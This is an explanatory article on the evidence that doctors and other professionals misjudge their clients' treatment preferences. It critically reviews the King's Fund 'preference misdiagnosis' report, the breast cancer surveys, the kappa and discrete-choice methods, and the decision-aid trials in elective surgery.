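# Evidence that professionals misjudge their clients' preferences

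## What it means to misjudge a client's preferences, and how it is measured

A preference misdiagnosis occurs when a professional wrongly infers what a client would choose if the client knew the options, their likely results and the uncertainties. Doctors, lawyers and other advisers have to infer clients' preferences all the time, because they must recommend something and few clients arrive with a settled, well-informed choice. The term comes from medicine. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the King's Fund, a British health policy charity, explained it through the stories of two women.

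Linda, aged 58, had surgery for breast cancer, but the pathologist found no cancer in the tissue. Staff had mixed up her biopsy results. The hospital immediately investigated, held those responsible to account and began working to prevent similar errors, and Linda considered suing. Susan, aged 78, already had heart failure and dreaded surgery, but her surgeon insisted. After her mastectomy, the pathologist confirmed that she had breast cancer. She later talked to a friend of the same age who had refused surgery for the same disease and taken hormone therapy to slow it, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would also have refused surgery if she had known about that option and the evidence for it, but she kept her regret to herself and nobody investigated her case.

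The two women are probably illustrations rather than case histories. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter version by the same three authors for the BMJ, a medical journal, introduces them with "let's consider". Their stories show what kind of error is at issue, but estimating how common it is requires other evidence.

### The definition

Mulley and his co-authors use "preference diagnosis" for the conclusion a doctor draws about which treatment a patient would pick with full information. They set it beside the medical diagnosis in a formula. Doctors, they argue, usually reason as if T = f(D): the treatment, T, is a function of the diagnosis, D, so whoever gets the diagnosis right gets the treatment right. Their replacement is

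T = f(DM, DP)

where DM is the medical diagnosis, DP is the preference diagnosis, and f stands for whatever rule combines them. The formula leaves that rule open. Its point is that two patients with the same DM can need different treatments because their DP differs. Where one treatment cures and has no serious rival, as when the right antibiotic clears a well-known bacterial infection, every plausible DP leads to the same T and the second term does no work. It matters where the options trade one good against another, such as length of life against its quality. The report's further claim, that the two diagnoses are of roughly equal importance across much of modern medicine, is a judgement, and the formula does nothing to establish it.

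The definition in the BMJ version includes confidence as well as knowledge. Its summary refers to what patients would choose if they were "sufficiently confident and well informed to decide on their own". Confidence matters because a patient can learn every relevant fact and still be unable to say what she wants.

The error is silent because nothing normally exposes it. Susan's operation was a success by every standard the hospital applied. A patient who never hears of an alternative has no reason to complain about missing it, and one who finds out afterwards, as Susan did, may see no point in complaining. Doctors face neither lawsuits nor lost income over it. Mulley and colleagues contrast this with business, where an executive who misreads customers can go bankrupt. Because the error is silent, doctors also don't get the feedback they could learn from, so a doctor may misread patients for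 a whole career and sincerely believe that he reads them well.

A professional may have to guess two kinds of client preference. A treatment preference is for an option, such as surgery or waiting, or perhaps settlement or trial in a lawsuit. An outcome preference is for a result, such as relief from symptoms or avoiding a particular side effect. Patients generally find outcome preferences easier to express, and become more likely to state a treatment preference as they learn more. Sometimes the two nearly coincide, since a woman who chooses mastectomy also chooses to live without the breast. Usually they differ, and a doctor can judge a patient's outcome preferences correctly and still misjudge which treatment the patient would prefer. Two patients may value every result identically but choose differently because only one will accept a 1% risk of dying in surgery, or because one cares more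 about the near future. In the report's example, a heart patient's great remaining hope is to attend his daughter's wedding in six months. He might reasonably decline surgery that may improve his long-term chances but lower his short-term ones.

The phrase "diagnosing preferences" had a mixed reception. A blog post at the BMJ called it "new jargon" for shared decision-making, which doctors had by then been hearing about for 20 years. In shared decision-making, the professional and client exchange evidence and preferences and decide together. The complaint is partly fair, but shared decision-making is a procedure, while a misdiagnosis is an error that can in principle be counted. Five years after the report, Elwyn, Cochran and Pignone (2017), in *Shared Decision Making*, were still writing about the importance of diagnosing preferences.

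### Can the expert overrule the client?

This definition could increase doctors' authority, which it was meant to limit. If the standard is what the client would want with full information, a professional who hears "no" can always answer that the client has not understood, and go on believing that an informed client would say "yes". Nothing the client says would then count as evidence that the professional guessed wrong.

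The authors consider a clearly stated treatment choice a strong indicator of the right preference diagnosis, though "not necessarily conclusive". They say a doctor who doubts that the patient understands the implications should say so and keep talking. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* treats a reported preference a little more cautiously, as an opinion based on what the patient knows at that moment. But it also gives a little more weight to an informed decision. When a well-informed patient announces a decision that fits her stated priorities, it says, the doctor has no diagnosis left to make, because the patient "has self diagnosed".

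This answers most of the objection, because the final test is still what the patient says, only later and with more knowledge. It doesn't settle who decides that the patient knows enough, and in practice the doctor does. The BMJ article advises doctors to support a "sensible" choice that seems consistent with the patient's priorities and otherwise to propose more discussion. A doctor who finds a refusal foolish could follow that advice exactly and keep proposing discussion until the patient gives in.

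There may be no single answer to what someone would want if informed. Mulley and colleagues accept that people construct preferences slowly, by learning, thinking and talking to others, and that wording affects the result. For example, patients react very differently to a 97% chance of surviving an operation than to a 3% chance of dying in it, though the two are equivalent. Two honest ways of informing a patient could therefore produce different preferences, and a doctor's guess might match only one of them.

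### Three ways of studying the guess

Only a prediction study directly tests a professional's guess about what a client wants. The professional records the guess, the client answers the same question separately, and the researchers compare the answers. Montgomery and Fahey, in *How do patients' treatment preferences compare with those of clinicians?*, describe an American example in which family physicians correctly perceived in 50% of cases whether the patient expected an antibiotic.

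The best prediction studies pair each professional with their own clients. Others compare groups, asking doctors what patients in general want and asking a separate sample of patients what they want. The breast cancer figures in the next section come from such comparisons. *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, on the blood cancer multiple myeloma, also compared the role in decisions that physicians believed patients preferred with the role that patients reported preferring. Group figures can mislead in either direction. If 50 of 100 patients want surgery and the doctors name 50 who they think do, but only 25 of the names are right, the totals match even though the doctors have misjudged half of their patients.

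A prediction study also depends on how well the client's answer reflects their preferences. If the client is poorly informed, a doctor who fails to predict the answer may still have correctly predicted what the client would choose with better information. Clients may also say what they think others want to hear. In *The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions*, every patient reported a specific treatment preference after seeing the doctor. Although patients answered privately on a tablet, the researchers could not rule out that some were trying to please the physician or a relative.

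A side-by-side study compares what professionals and clients would each choose for themselves. Montgomery and Fahey ranked this design highest, provided both groups answer in the same way, but they found only one such study of a real decision. It matched 52 pregnant doctors with similar women outside medicine. Sixteen of the doctors had a caesarean section, against 14 of the other women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other studies of this type that they found used imaginary choices. In a Canadian study, 49% of patients with mildly raised blood pressure would take drugs for it when their five-year risk of heart disease or stroke was 2%, against 64% of family physicians. By contrast, cancer patients about to start chemotherapy would accept a harsh course of it for a 1% chance of cure, while cancer specialists, nurses, general practitioners and members of the public wanted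 a chance of between 10% and 50%.

Later work has mostly used the discrete choice experiment, a survey that infers the weight people give to each feature of an option from their repeated choices between options. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies, 23 of them discrete choice experiments, and found that patients ranked health benefits higher than physicians did, while physicians gave more weight to adverse effects. Such results show that professionals and clients want different things, but not that professionals are unaware of the difference. An oncologist who would refuse chemotherapy herself may know that her patient wants it. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a physician's own preferences from a physician's judgement about patients. The difference in preferences would be an estimate of error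 if professionals assumed that clients want what they themselves want, but showing that they assume this requires separate evidence.

An information study compares clients' choices with and without full information, leaving out the professional. Researchers either question the same people before and after informing them, or give a decision aid to a randomly chosen half of the participants. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or web tool that sets out options and outcomes and helps people weigh them. Mulley and colleagues cite a study of the blood test that screens for prostate cancer. After about 15 minutes with a video and a short discussion, the share of men who could answer basic questions correctly rose from 10–40%, depending on the question, to 70–90%, and the share choosing the test fell from 98% to 50%. Trials in elective surgery use the same design.

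This design shows how many choices depend on missing knowledge, but it usually understates the number because opposite switches cancel out. If ten patients switch to surgery and ten switch away from it, the totals stay the same. The design also doesn't measure what doctors believed their patients wanted, because no doctor recorded a guess. To conclude from a changed choice that a doctor misdiagnosed the patient's preference, one has to assume that the doctor took the uninformed choice, or his own recommendation, for the patient's informed preference.

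In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026) used a mixed design that compared the treatment oncologists advised with the treatment patients preferred. The patients, from ten Dutch centres, had pancreatic cancer that had spread. Oncologists recorded their advice after the first consultation, and patients later entered their preference in an online decision aid, typically after some days to think. The two differed for 22 of 59 patients (37%). Of the ten patients who wanted supportive care alone, nine had an oncologist who favoured chemotherapy. Graus and colleagues explain that the study did not test how well oncologists predicted preferences. Some oncologists may have named the best option for a patient who wanted active treatment. Some patients may also have changed their minds before entering a preference, and without a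 control group the study cannot show whether the decision aid caused this.

Mulley and colleagues argue indirectly, from regional differences in health care use. Older Americans in Miami use about three times as much health care per head as those in Minneapolis. They list five possible sources of such variation and argue that three are small: failures to deliver treatments known to work, real regional differences in what patients want, and regional differences in health. The other two are that doctors disagree about what treatments do and that they misjudge what patients want. Mulley and colleagues admit that no existing data can show how much of the variation comes from each of these two. They still treat the share due to misjudgement as large, partly because the variation persists after good evidence about a treatment appears. This persistence is suggestive at best, since doctors can ignore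 evidence for reasons unrelated to patients' wishes.

The report's main proposal is to turn the information study into a routine check. The health service would pick a random sample of patients after the treatment decision but before the treatment, give them a crash course in the evidence, test what they had learned and ask, "Have you changed your mind?" Each "yes" would count as a preference misdiagnosis. The scheme's great merit is that patients themselves determine whether their preferences were misjudged. But it would also count an error against a doctor who had suspected that the patient would regret her choice and deferred to it anyway.

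It would need many decision aids, and two of the authors declared interests in them. Mulley received fees for consulting on the content and design of decision aids, and royalties from a company that distributes them. Elwyn founded a group that makes free one-page comparison tools, and advised a commercial firm in the field. Most of the studies the paper cites are other people's work, so these interests are a reason to check how the studies were selected more than to doubt the individual figures.

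### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest score in prediction studies is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the professional's guess matches the client's own answer. It overstates the skill of professionals who just guess what most people want. If 80 of 100 clients want option X and 20 want option Y, a professional who never asks and always guesses X is right 80% of the time.

Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

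kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the professional's guesses were assigned to the clients at random. For someone who guesses X 80 times and Y 20 times, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table gives invented results for three professionals with the same 100 clients.

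| Professional | Wants X, guess X | Wants X, guess Y | Wants Y, guess X | Wants Y, guess Y | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always guesses X | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| C | 55 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 75% | 53% | 0.47 |

A and B have the same agreement rate, but only B has learned anything about individual clients. All of A's mistakes involve clients in the minority. C agrees with clients less often than A does but has the highest kappa, because C identifies every client who wants Y.

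Kappa can also mislead, because a few mistakes lower it sharply when nearly all clients want the same thing. If 95 of 100 clients want X, and a professional guesses X for 95 clients and is right about 92 of them, agreement is 94% but kappa is only 0.37. Both measures also ignore the direction of mistakes, so an unwanted operation counts the same as a wanted operation that wasn't performed.

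## What doctors think patients care about most

The most quoted figures on preference misdiagnosis concern breast cancer. According to Mulley and colleagues, doctors believe that 71% of patients rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% do. Among patients considering chemotherapy, doctors believe that 96% rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but only 59% do. Mulley and colleagues call such gaps "breathtaking" and treat them as evidence about doctors in general. The figures probably come from a very small survey that supports a much narrower conclusion.

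### The survey behind the figures

Mulley and colleagues credit the numbers to a 2010 paper by the breast reconstruction surgeon Clara Lee and others. The data almost certainly come from a survey that Lee, Levin and Sepucha had already presented at a conference, in *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (2008). Breast cancer survivors and health professionals rated a list of facts and values from 1 to 4 for importance to patients' decisions, then picked the three most important. Fourteen professionals and 15 patients answered about surgery, and another 27 professionals and 17 patients answered about adjuvant therapy, the drug treatment that may follow surgery. These sample sizes reproduce all four percentages: 10 of 14 is 71%, 1 of 15 is 7%, 26 of 27 is 96% and 10 of 17 is 59%.

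The survey was meant to help choose items for a questionnaire. *Measuring decision quality* (Lee, Wetschler and colleagues, 2014) describes the 17 patients and 27 professionals as convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. The professionals judged what matters to patients in general, so the survey did not test whether a surgeon knew what mattered to a particular woman.

If the figures do come from this survey, "a top priority" means one of three choices, and the usual wording misdescribes the professionals' answers. The 96% means that 26 of 27 professionals named long life among the three things that matter most to patients, not that any doctor estimated that 96% of patients want above all to live as long as possible. Suppose that 59% of patients put long life in their top three and that no other goal does better. Every professional who knew this would name long life, and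 the professionals' figure would be 100%. The gap between 96% and 59% could therefore arise without any error by the professionals.

The other gap is harder to dismiss. Ten of 14 professionals put keeping the breast among the three things they thought mattered most to patients, but only one patient in 15 put it in her top three. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, even in groups this small. But the patients had already been treated, and a woman who has lived for some time without a breast may care less about it than she did before the operation, when her surgeon had to advise her. The professionals may have been right about newly diagnosed patients even though they disagreed with survivors.

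The rest of the survey has had much less attention. Professionals and patients differed significantly on 10 of 27 values and 5 of 36 facts. With so few respondents, the groups may also have differed on other items without the survey detecting it. Conversely, about three of the 63 comparisons would come out significant by chance. The table shows the clearest differences. Some rows give the share who called an item important and others the share who called it unimportant, so the last column names the group that gave it more weight.

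| Decision | Item and rating | Patients | Professionals | More weight from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Facts about satisfaction with the breast's appearance: very or extremely important | 35% | 87% | Professionals |
| Surgery | Facts about survival: extremely important | 29% | 80% | Professionals |
| Surgery | Avoiding complications of radiation: not important | 46% | 7% | Professionals |
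| Reconstruction | Avoiding a prosthesis: very or extremely important | 77% | 28% | Patients |
| Reconstruction | Looking natural naked: very or extremely important | 46% | 71% | Professionals |
| Adjuvant therapy | The fact that it reduces recurrence more than it improves survival: very or extremely important | 100% | 17% | Patients |
| Adjuvant therapy | Preserving fertility: not important | 87% | 4% | Professionals |

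The fertility result shows how easily comparing groups can mislead. In the same team's later, larger survey, the patients' average age was 57. If the first group was similar, most patients in it had no fertility left to preserve, while the professionals may have been thinking of younger patients, whose fertility chemotherapy threatens. An oncologist who knows an individual patient's age would be unlikely to make the mistake the figures suggest.

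*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* nevertheless suggests using such data as a starting point for understanding what individual patients want, and gives the 7% as its example of a useful fact. But the 7% is one woman out of 15, which is compatible with a true share among breast cancer patients of anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. It is also weak evidence of which operation women want. In a later randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a Decision Aid Plus Standard Care in Surgical Management* (2023), 169 of 242 women with early breast cancer (70%) wanted a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and leaves the breast. The two results need not conflict, because a woman can prefer the smaller operation even if keeping her breast is not among her three main concerns. However, a surgeon who took the 7% to mean that few patients mind a mastectomy would be wrong about most of them.

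### Goals and the surgery women received

If surgeons badly misread what women care about, we would expect many women to have operations that don't suit their goals. Lee's group looked for such mismatches using a questionnaire developed from the first survey. Most women with early breast cancer can choose between mastectomy and lumpectomy followed by radiation. Survival is the same either way, so the better choice depends on how a woman feels about her appearance, radiation, further operations and the risk that cancer returns in the breast.

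In *Measuring decision quality*, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) analysed replies from 440 women at four American sites, on average two and a half years after diagnosis. Each woman rated eight goals, such as keeping her breast or avoiding radiation, from 0 to 10. The researchers used a regression model to estimate each woman's probability of having had a mastectomy from her ratings and the stage of her cancer. Her treatment counted as matching her goals if she had a mastectomy and the probability was at least 50%, or a lumpectomy and the probability was below 50%. The match rate, which the researchers call concordance, was 89%.

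This survey recorded the treatment women received, so it doesn't measure surgeons' guesses about what they wanted. It does set a rough limit on the harm that wrong guesses could have done, but the 89% match rate makes the surgeons look better than it should. About 62% of the women had kept the breast, so predicting lumpectomy for everyone, regardless of goals, would have matched roughly that many, or slightly more after the researchers excluded women whose lumpectomy had led to a mastectomy. The researchers also estimated the link between goals and treatment from the same women the model then classified. If surgeons everywhere had steered women who dreaded radiation towards lumpectomy, the model would have treated that dread as a predictor of lumpectomy and counted those women as well matched.

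Hindsight is also a problem, because the women stated their goals after surgery. A woman who has had a mastectomy has a motive to say that removing the breast for peace of mind was important to her. About 11% of the women skipped that item, and 94% of those had had a lumpectomy, which suggests that they read it as a question about an operation they hadn't had. Lee, Belkora and colleagues (2011) reduced the delay in *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery* by surveying 266 women one to three months after surgery. They found almost the same match rate, 90.9%, but these women had also stated their goals after the operation. In the larger survey, women whose treatment matched their goals were no more confident about the decision than the others and regretted it no less, which is odd if the score separates good decisions from bad ones.

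The match also doesn't show whether the women understood their options. *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery* (Lee, Belkora and colleagues, 2009), an earlier analysis of the larger survey, reported an average knowledge score of 52%. Only 56% of the women knew that the two operations give equal survival. A woman who wrongly believed that mastectomy would lengthen her life might rate removing the breast for peace of mind at 10, have a mastectomy and count as well matched. Her surgeon would have judged her preference correctly, but better information might have changed it.

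The method did not work for chemotherapy. Lee, Wetschler and colleagues restricted the comparison to 237 women with stage I cancer, for whom chemotherapy improves survival only slightly and guidelines leave the choice open. None of the women's goals predicted whether they had received chemotherapy. The only independent predictors were age and the tumour's hormone receptors, which determine whether hormone therapy can work. The model's predictions were still right for 77.6% of the women, but that rate is almost no guide to their preferences, because the model could rely on those two medical facts and nearly two-thirds of the women had not had chemotherapy.

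The most likely explanation is that the doctors decided on medical grounds, since most patients reported that nobody had asked which treatment they preferred. The questionnaire may also be part of the explanation, because so many women gave top ratings to two of its five goals that those ratings could hardly distinguish one woman from another. The women also weren't in a good position to state an informed preference. Only 30% knew that fewer than half of women with early breast cancer would eventually die of it without chemotherapy or hormone therapy, and 41% said they weren't sure. Among the professionals, 79% answered that question correctly, but only 54% knew that more than half of such women would be free of cancer after ten years without either treatment.

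### Reconstruction, and a stricter standard

UT Austin News' *Half of Breast Cancer Patients Get 'Low-Quality' Decision Support* describes a 2017 study in which Lee's team assessed the breast reconstruction decisions of 126 women at a cancer hospital in North Carolina. The team counted a decision as good only if the woman understood at least half of the important facts about reconstruction and her choice fitted her preferences on things like appearance, recovery time and the risk of complications. Just 43% of the women met both conditions.

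Not all of the other 57% had their preferences misdiagnosed, since the group includes women who got the treatment they wanted but failed the knowledge test. Only 14% of the women had a good grasp of the complications, and the chance of a major one in the first two years is between 16% and 40%. Lee said that many were very concerned about complications without knowing how likely they were. A surgeon who simply asks such a woman "do you want reconstruction?" will get a misleading answer, because the treatment she says she wants conflicts with the outcome she prefers.

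The 43% therefore doesn't contradict the 89%. The earlier surveys covered a different operation, and their figure measured only whether treatment matched goals, with knowledge reported separately. Women answered about half of the knowledge questions correctly on average, so the figure would have been far lower too if it had required both.

The 2023 trial offers a more direct test, because it compared the operation each woman said she preferred with the one she had. The two matched for 57.9% of women who received standard care alone, and for 71.3% and 75.3% in two groups that also received a decision aid. But 23% of the standard-care group were unsure what they wanted, about twice the share in the other groups, and the analysis appears to count unsure women as unmatched, since it covers 229 women although only 206 had named an operation. If so, about three-quarters of the women who named an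 operation had it under standard care, compared with around 80% of those who also received the aid. On this reading, the aid mostly helped women make up their minds and did less to help surgeons respect their decisions, which is the effect that would mean fewer wrong guesses.

A mismatch can also arise without a mistake by the surgeon, because a large tumour may rule out the operation a woman wants, or she may change her mind after speaking to her surgeon. In this trial, as in the surveys, nobody recorded what the surgeon thought she wanted.

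### How a discrete choice experiment works

Treatment decisions depend on how much of one goal a person would give up for another. Asking people to rate goals one at a time is a poor way to measure this, because almost everybody says that long life and avoiding serious side effects are both extremely important. A discrete choice experiment measures the trade-off by making people choose between options that differ in both.

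Suppose that a drug has two attributes, the extra months of life it gives and the risk of severe nausea. A respondent sees two drugs:

- Drug A gives 12 extra months with a 30% risk of severe nausea.
- Drug B gives 6 extra months with a 10% risk.

She picks one, then faces another pair with different numbers, and so on. The researchers assume that each drug has a value to her, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights:

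V = (a × months) + (b × risk in percentage points)

Here *a* is the weight on a month of life and *b*, which is normally negative, is the weight on one percentage point of risk. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The probability of choosing drug A is 50% when the two drugs have the same value, and it approaches 100% as A becomes more attractive. A computer then searches for the weights that make the respondents' actual choices most likely.

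The table shows invented results for patients choosing for themselves, physicians choosing for themselves, and the same physicians then choosing as they think patients would.

| Who chooses, and for whom | Weight on one month | Weight on one point of risk | Extra risk accepted for one more month | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, for themselves | 0.20 | −0.04 | 5 points | 60% |
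| Physicians, for themselves | 0.20 | −0.08 | 2.5 points | 40% |
| Physicians, as they think patients would | 0.20 | −0.05 | 4 points | 55% |

For patients, drug A is worth (0.20 × 12) − (0.04 × 30) = 1.2 and drug B is worth (0.20 × 6) − (0.04 × 10) = 0.8. The difference of 0.4 gives a 60% probability of choosing A. The exchange rate in the fourth column is the weight on a month divided by the weight on a point of risk, and it is usually the most useful result. These patients would accept twice as much extra risk of nausea for a month of life as the physicians would. Yet the physicians predict the patients' exchange rate fairly well, which a reader could not tell from the first two rows alone.

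Most comparisons of physicians and patients are side-by-side studies, which have only those two rows. Adding the third row would make them prediction studies, but the predictions would be only about the average patient.

Comparing patients' weights directly with physicians' can be misleading. If one group answers more erratically, perhaps because its members are tired or find the task confusing, all its weights shrink towards zero. Patients with weights of 0.10 and −0.02 would have the same exchange rate as those in the table, but they would seem to care half as much about everything, even if they were only more confused.

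Rankings also depend on the range of options in the survey. Between drugs A and B, the extra six months of survival add 1.2 to a drug's value for a patient and the extra 20 percentage points of nausea risk subtract 0.8, so survival seems to matter more. If the survey had let the risk vary from 10% to 70%, the full range would have subtracted 2.4, and nausea would have ranked first with the same weights. A statement such as "patients rank survival first" is therefore meaningful only for the range the researchers chose, and physicians' and patients' rankings can be compared only if both groups saw the same range.

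### Errors in both directions

The breast cancer surveys only partly support the idea that doctors who misread patients mostly give them too much treatment. Susan's unwanted mastectomy might suggest this, and Mulley and colleagues encourage the view when they argue that fully informed patients choose fewer treatments and that the NHS could therefore save billions of pounds.

For surgery, the errors seem to be the opposite of Susan's. Lee, Belkora and colleagues found in 2011 that 93.7% of women whose goals pointed to lumpectomy had one, but only 82.8% of women whose goals pointed to mastectomy had a mastectomy. Patients reported that professionals had mentioned the advantages of lumpectomy to 86% of them but the advantages of mastectomy to only 50%. One would expect this of surgeons who overestimate how much women want to keep the breast, as 10 of the 14 professionals in the first survey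 apparently did. But surgeons may also have favoured lumpectomy because it is the smaller operation with equal survival, or because some health systems had treated a high rate of breast-conserving surgery as a sign of good care. They could have known that a patient wanted a mastectomy and tried to talk her out of it.

Slides published by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, list other cases of undertreatment from the same research programme: 18% of women preferred a mastectomy but had a lumpectomy, 20% preferred reconstruction but didn't have it, and 16% preferred chemotherapy but didn't have it. These are probably shares of the women who wanted each treatment, since the first figure is close to the 17% in the 2011 survey. In the 2017 study of reconstruction, however, Lee reported that "quite a few had more treatment than they preferred", meaning that they had reconstruction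 that didn't fit their goals.

The side-by-side studies also show that doctors' priorities don't differ from patients' in one consistent direction. The cancer review by Zhang and colleagues suggests that an oncologist who assumed patients shared her priorities would offer too little treatment, while the Canadian study of mildly raised blood pressure suggests that a family physician who assumed the same would offer too much. Recommending less treatment across the board would bring a doctor closer to what the blood pressure patients wanted but further from what many of the cancer patients wanted.

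## Elective surgery: how choices change when patients are informed

Doctors can schedule elective surgery in advance because there is no emergency. The patient usually has time to think and a real alternative to surgery, so researchers can inform some patients thoroughly and see what they choose. Mulley and colleagues regard the results as the clearest and most direct evidence of preference misdiagnosis. The studies suggest that many patients would choose differently if they knew more. They are much weaker evidence about what surgeons believe, and a recent review undermines the claim that informed patients generally want less surgery.

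### What a decision aid contains

Most of these studies inform patients with a decision aid. Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, reviewed such aids in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). According to the review, an aid must at least state the decision the patient faces, give evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and help her work out how much those benefits and harms matter to her. An ordinary information leaflet usually doesn't do the last of these.

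An early example is a programme for men with benign prostate disease, a non-cancerous growth of the prostate that interferes with urination. Surgery can relieve the symptoms, but many men have sexual problems afterwards. The programme ran on an interactive videodisc and compared surgery with "watchful waiting", in which doctors monitor the condition and postpone treatment. *Empowering patient choice* (Hollands, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten newer aids for the same disease. In some, a man scores his symptoms or enters the size of his prostate. One uses his medical details and a ranking of his preferences to produce a personal report.

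Patients mostly use decision aids by themselves, on a screen. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 58 reports of 52 randomised trials, and 45 of the reports were about self-administered aids. These improved patients' knowledge more than aids delivered by a clinician. Only 39 of the reports took account of patients' values, so about a third of the aids seem to have lacked a part that Cochrane treats as essential.

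Decision aids add little time to consultations, though doctors often worry that they take up too much. In the Cochrane review, consultations were not any longer when patients used the aid beforehand, and were a minute and a half longer when they used it with the clinician.

### The main studies

Mulley and colleagues cite a pilot of the prostate programme in which 40% fewer men wanted surgery once they understood the trade-off between urinary symptoms and sexual side effects. *The effect of a shared decisionmaking program on rates of surgery* (Wagner, Barrett and colleagues, 1995) examined two urology groups that used the programme's videodisc in two large prepaid group practices, and compared their surgery trends with those in regions of the same practices that didn't use it. The regions were not assigned at random, and urologists who took on the pilot may already have been losing enthusiasm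 for the operation.

Two randomised trials followed, which Mulley and colleagues mention in a footnote. One showed the same 40% reduction but had too few patients to rule out chance, so it could also be read as failing to confirm the pilot. The other, with 112 men from 33 British general practices, showed an increase in the share choosing surgery but was also too small to be conclusive.

A much larger study found no significant change. Piercy, Deber and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of a shared decision-making program on patients with benign prostatic hyperplasia*, questioned 678 men at eight Canadian centres before and after they watched the programme. Men who already had a treatment preference generally kept it, while almost half of the undecided men formed one. Asking the same men twice is a more direct test of whether they changed their minds than comparing regions. But the study had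 no control group, and some men may have learned the essentials from a urologist before the first questionnaire. Even so, the result casts doubt on 40% as a general estimate.

The options for abnormal uterine bleeding range from removing the uterus to waiting for the menopause. Mulley and colleagues cite a British randomised trial in which 48% of women had surgery under usual care, compared with 38% of those who received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences. The interview may have mattered as much as the information, because a woman who has just explained her priorities to an interviewer is better prepared to explain them to a gynaecologist.

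The angina study was a randomised trial in Toronto. Angina is chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries, which surgeons can bypass and cardiologists can widen. *Interventions to Facilitate Shared Decision-Making Using Decision Aids with Coronary Heart Disease* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trial included 187 patients who could have had either procedure or continued with drugs. Ninety received an interactive video and a brochure about the three options, and 97 received no extra material. Mulley was a founding director of the foundation that produced this decision aid. In the group given the aid, 58% preferred a procedure, compared with 75% in the other group.

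Mulley and colleagues attribute the difference to the false belief that opening or bypassing a clogged artery lowers the risk of a heart attack. In a later American study, 88% of patients believed this. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence they call definitive dates from 2007, seven years after the Toronto trial, so the video cannot have relied on it.

In the back pain study, information had opposite effects on the choices of patients with two conditions. A herniated disc, in which material from a spinal disc bulges out and can press on a nerve, tends to get better without surgery, while spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, tends not to. Among patients with herniated discs, 32% of those who were fully informed chose surgery, compared with 47% of the others. Among patients with spinal stenosis, the figures were 39% and 29%. In both groups, the informed patients leaned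 more towards the option that the evidence favoured.

In a Canadian study of joint replacement by Hawker and colleagues (2001), expert physicians identified suitable candidates from medical information alone. After a standard conversation about the options and likely results, only 8–15% of those candidates wanted the operation. Mulley and colleagues point out that guideline writers typically rely on expert opinion of this kind.

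The very large gap shows how badly the rule T = f(D), which derives the treatment from the medical diagnosis alone, would serve these patients if anyone applied it literally. It doesn't measure how often experts misdiagnose preferences, because these experts had no information about preferences and weren't trying to guess them. The percentage also may not apply in a surgeon's clinic, where patients are probably keener on surgery than candidates chosen on medical criteria.

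Group Health, a health system in Washington state, introduced decision aids into routine care. Arterburn and colleagues (2012) linked this to sharply lower rates of hip and knee surgery and to lower costs. *Decision aids for benign prostatic hyperplasia and prostate cancer* (2015) describes a later project in which Group Health told its urologists to order an aid for every man with either condition. Group Health's *Implementing decision aids affects care decisions in urology* (2015) reports that surgery for benign prostate disease fell over six months, but that the total cost of the patients' care did not fall significantly.

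A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall in prostate surgery was due to the decision aids. Only 22% of men who had recently taken drugs for benign prostate disease received one. Even if the aid cut surgery by 40% among those who received it, the rate for the whole group would fall by only about 9%. A much larger drop would suggest another cause, perhaps that urologists had become more cautious with all their patients.

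### What the pooled trials show

The 2024 Cochrane review covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, including many about screening and drugs. The table gives its main results and the reviewers' rating of how certain each one is.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
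| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Passive role, with the clinician in control | 28% fewer people | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

The result for choices that match patients' values is the most relevant to preference misdiagnosis. If 40% of patients made an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would raise the share to 70%. Some of that increase may reflect better knowledge more than better matching, because a matching choice counts only if the patient is informed, as in the breast reconstruction study.

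Patients who use a decision aid regret their decisions about as much as patients who receive usual care. If usual care often gave people treatment they didn't want, we would expect the patients with an aid to have less regret. The best reply is that regret depends on finding out about other options, as Susan did when a friend told her about the alternative to her mastectomy. Many patients could therefore have received treatment they didn't want without knowing it, but equal regret is hardly evidence that they did.

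Earlier editions of the review included an overall figure for surgery, but the main results of the 2024 edition don't. Mulley and colleagues cite the 2011 edition, in which demand for major elective surgery fell by 20% across 11 trials. The reduction was 21% across 15 trials in a later edition and 14% across 18 trials in the 2017 edition. The 2017 result became statistically significant only after the reviewers removed a trial on preventive mastectomy for women who carry a breast cancer gene.

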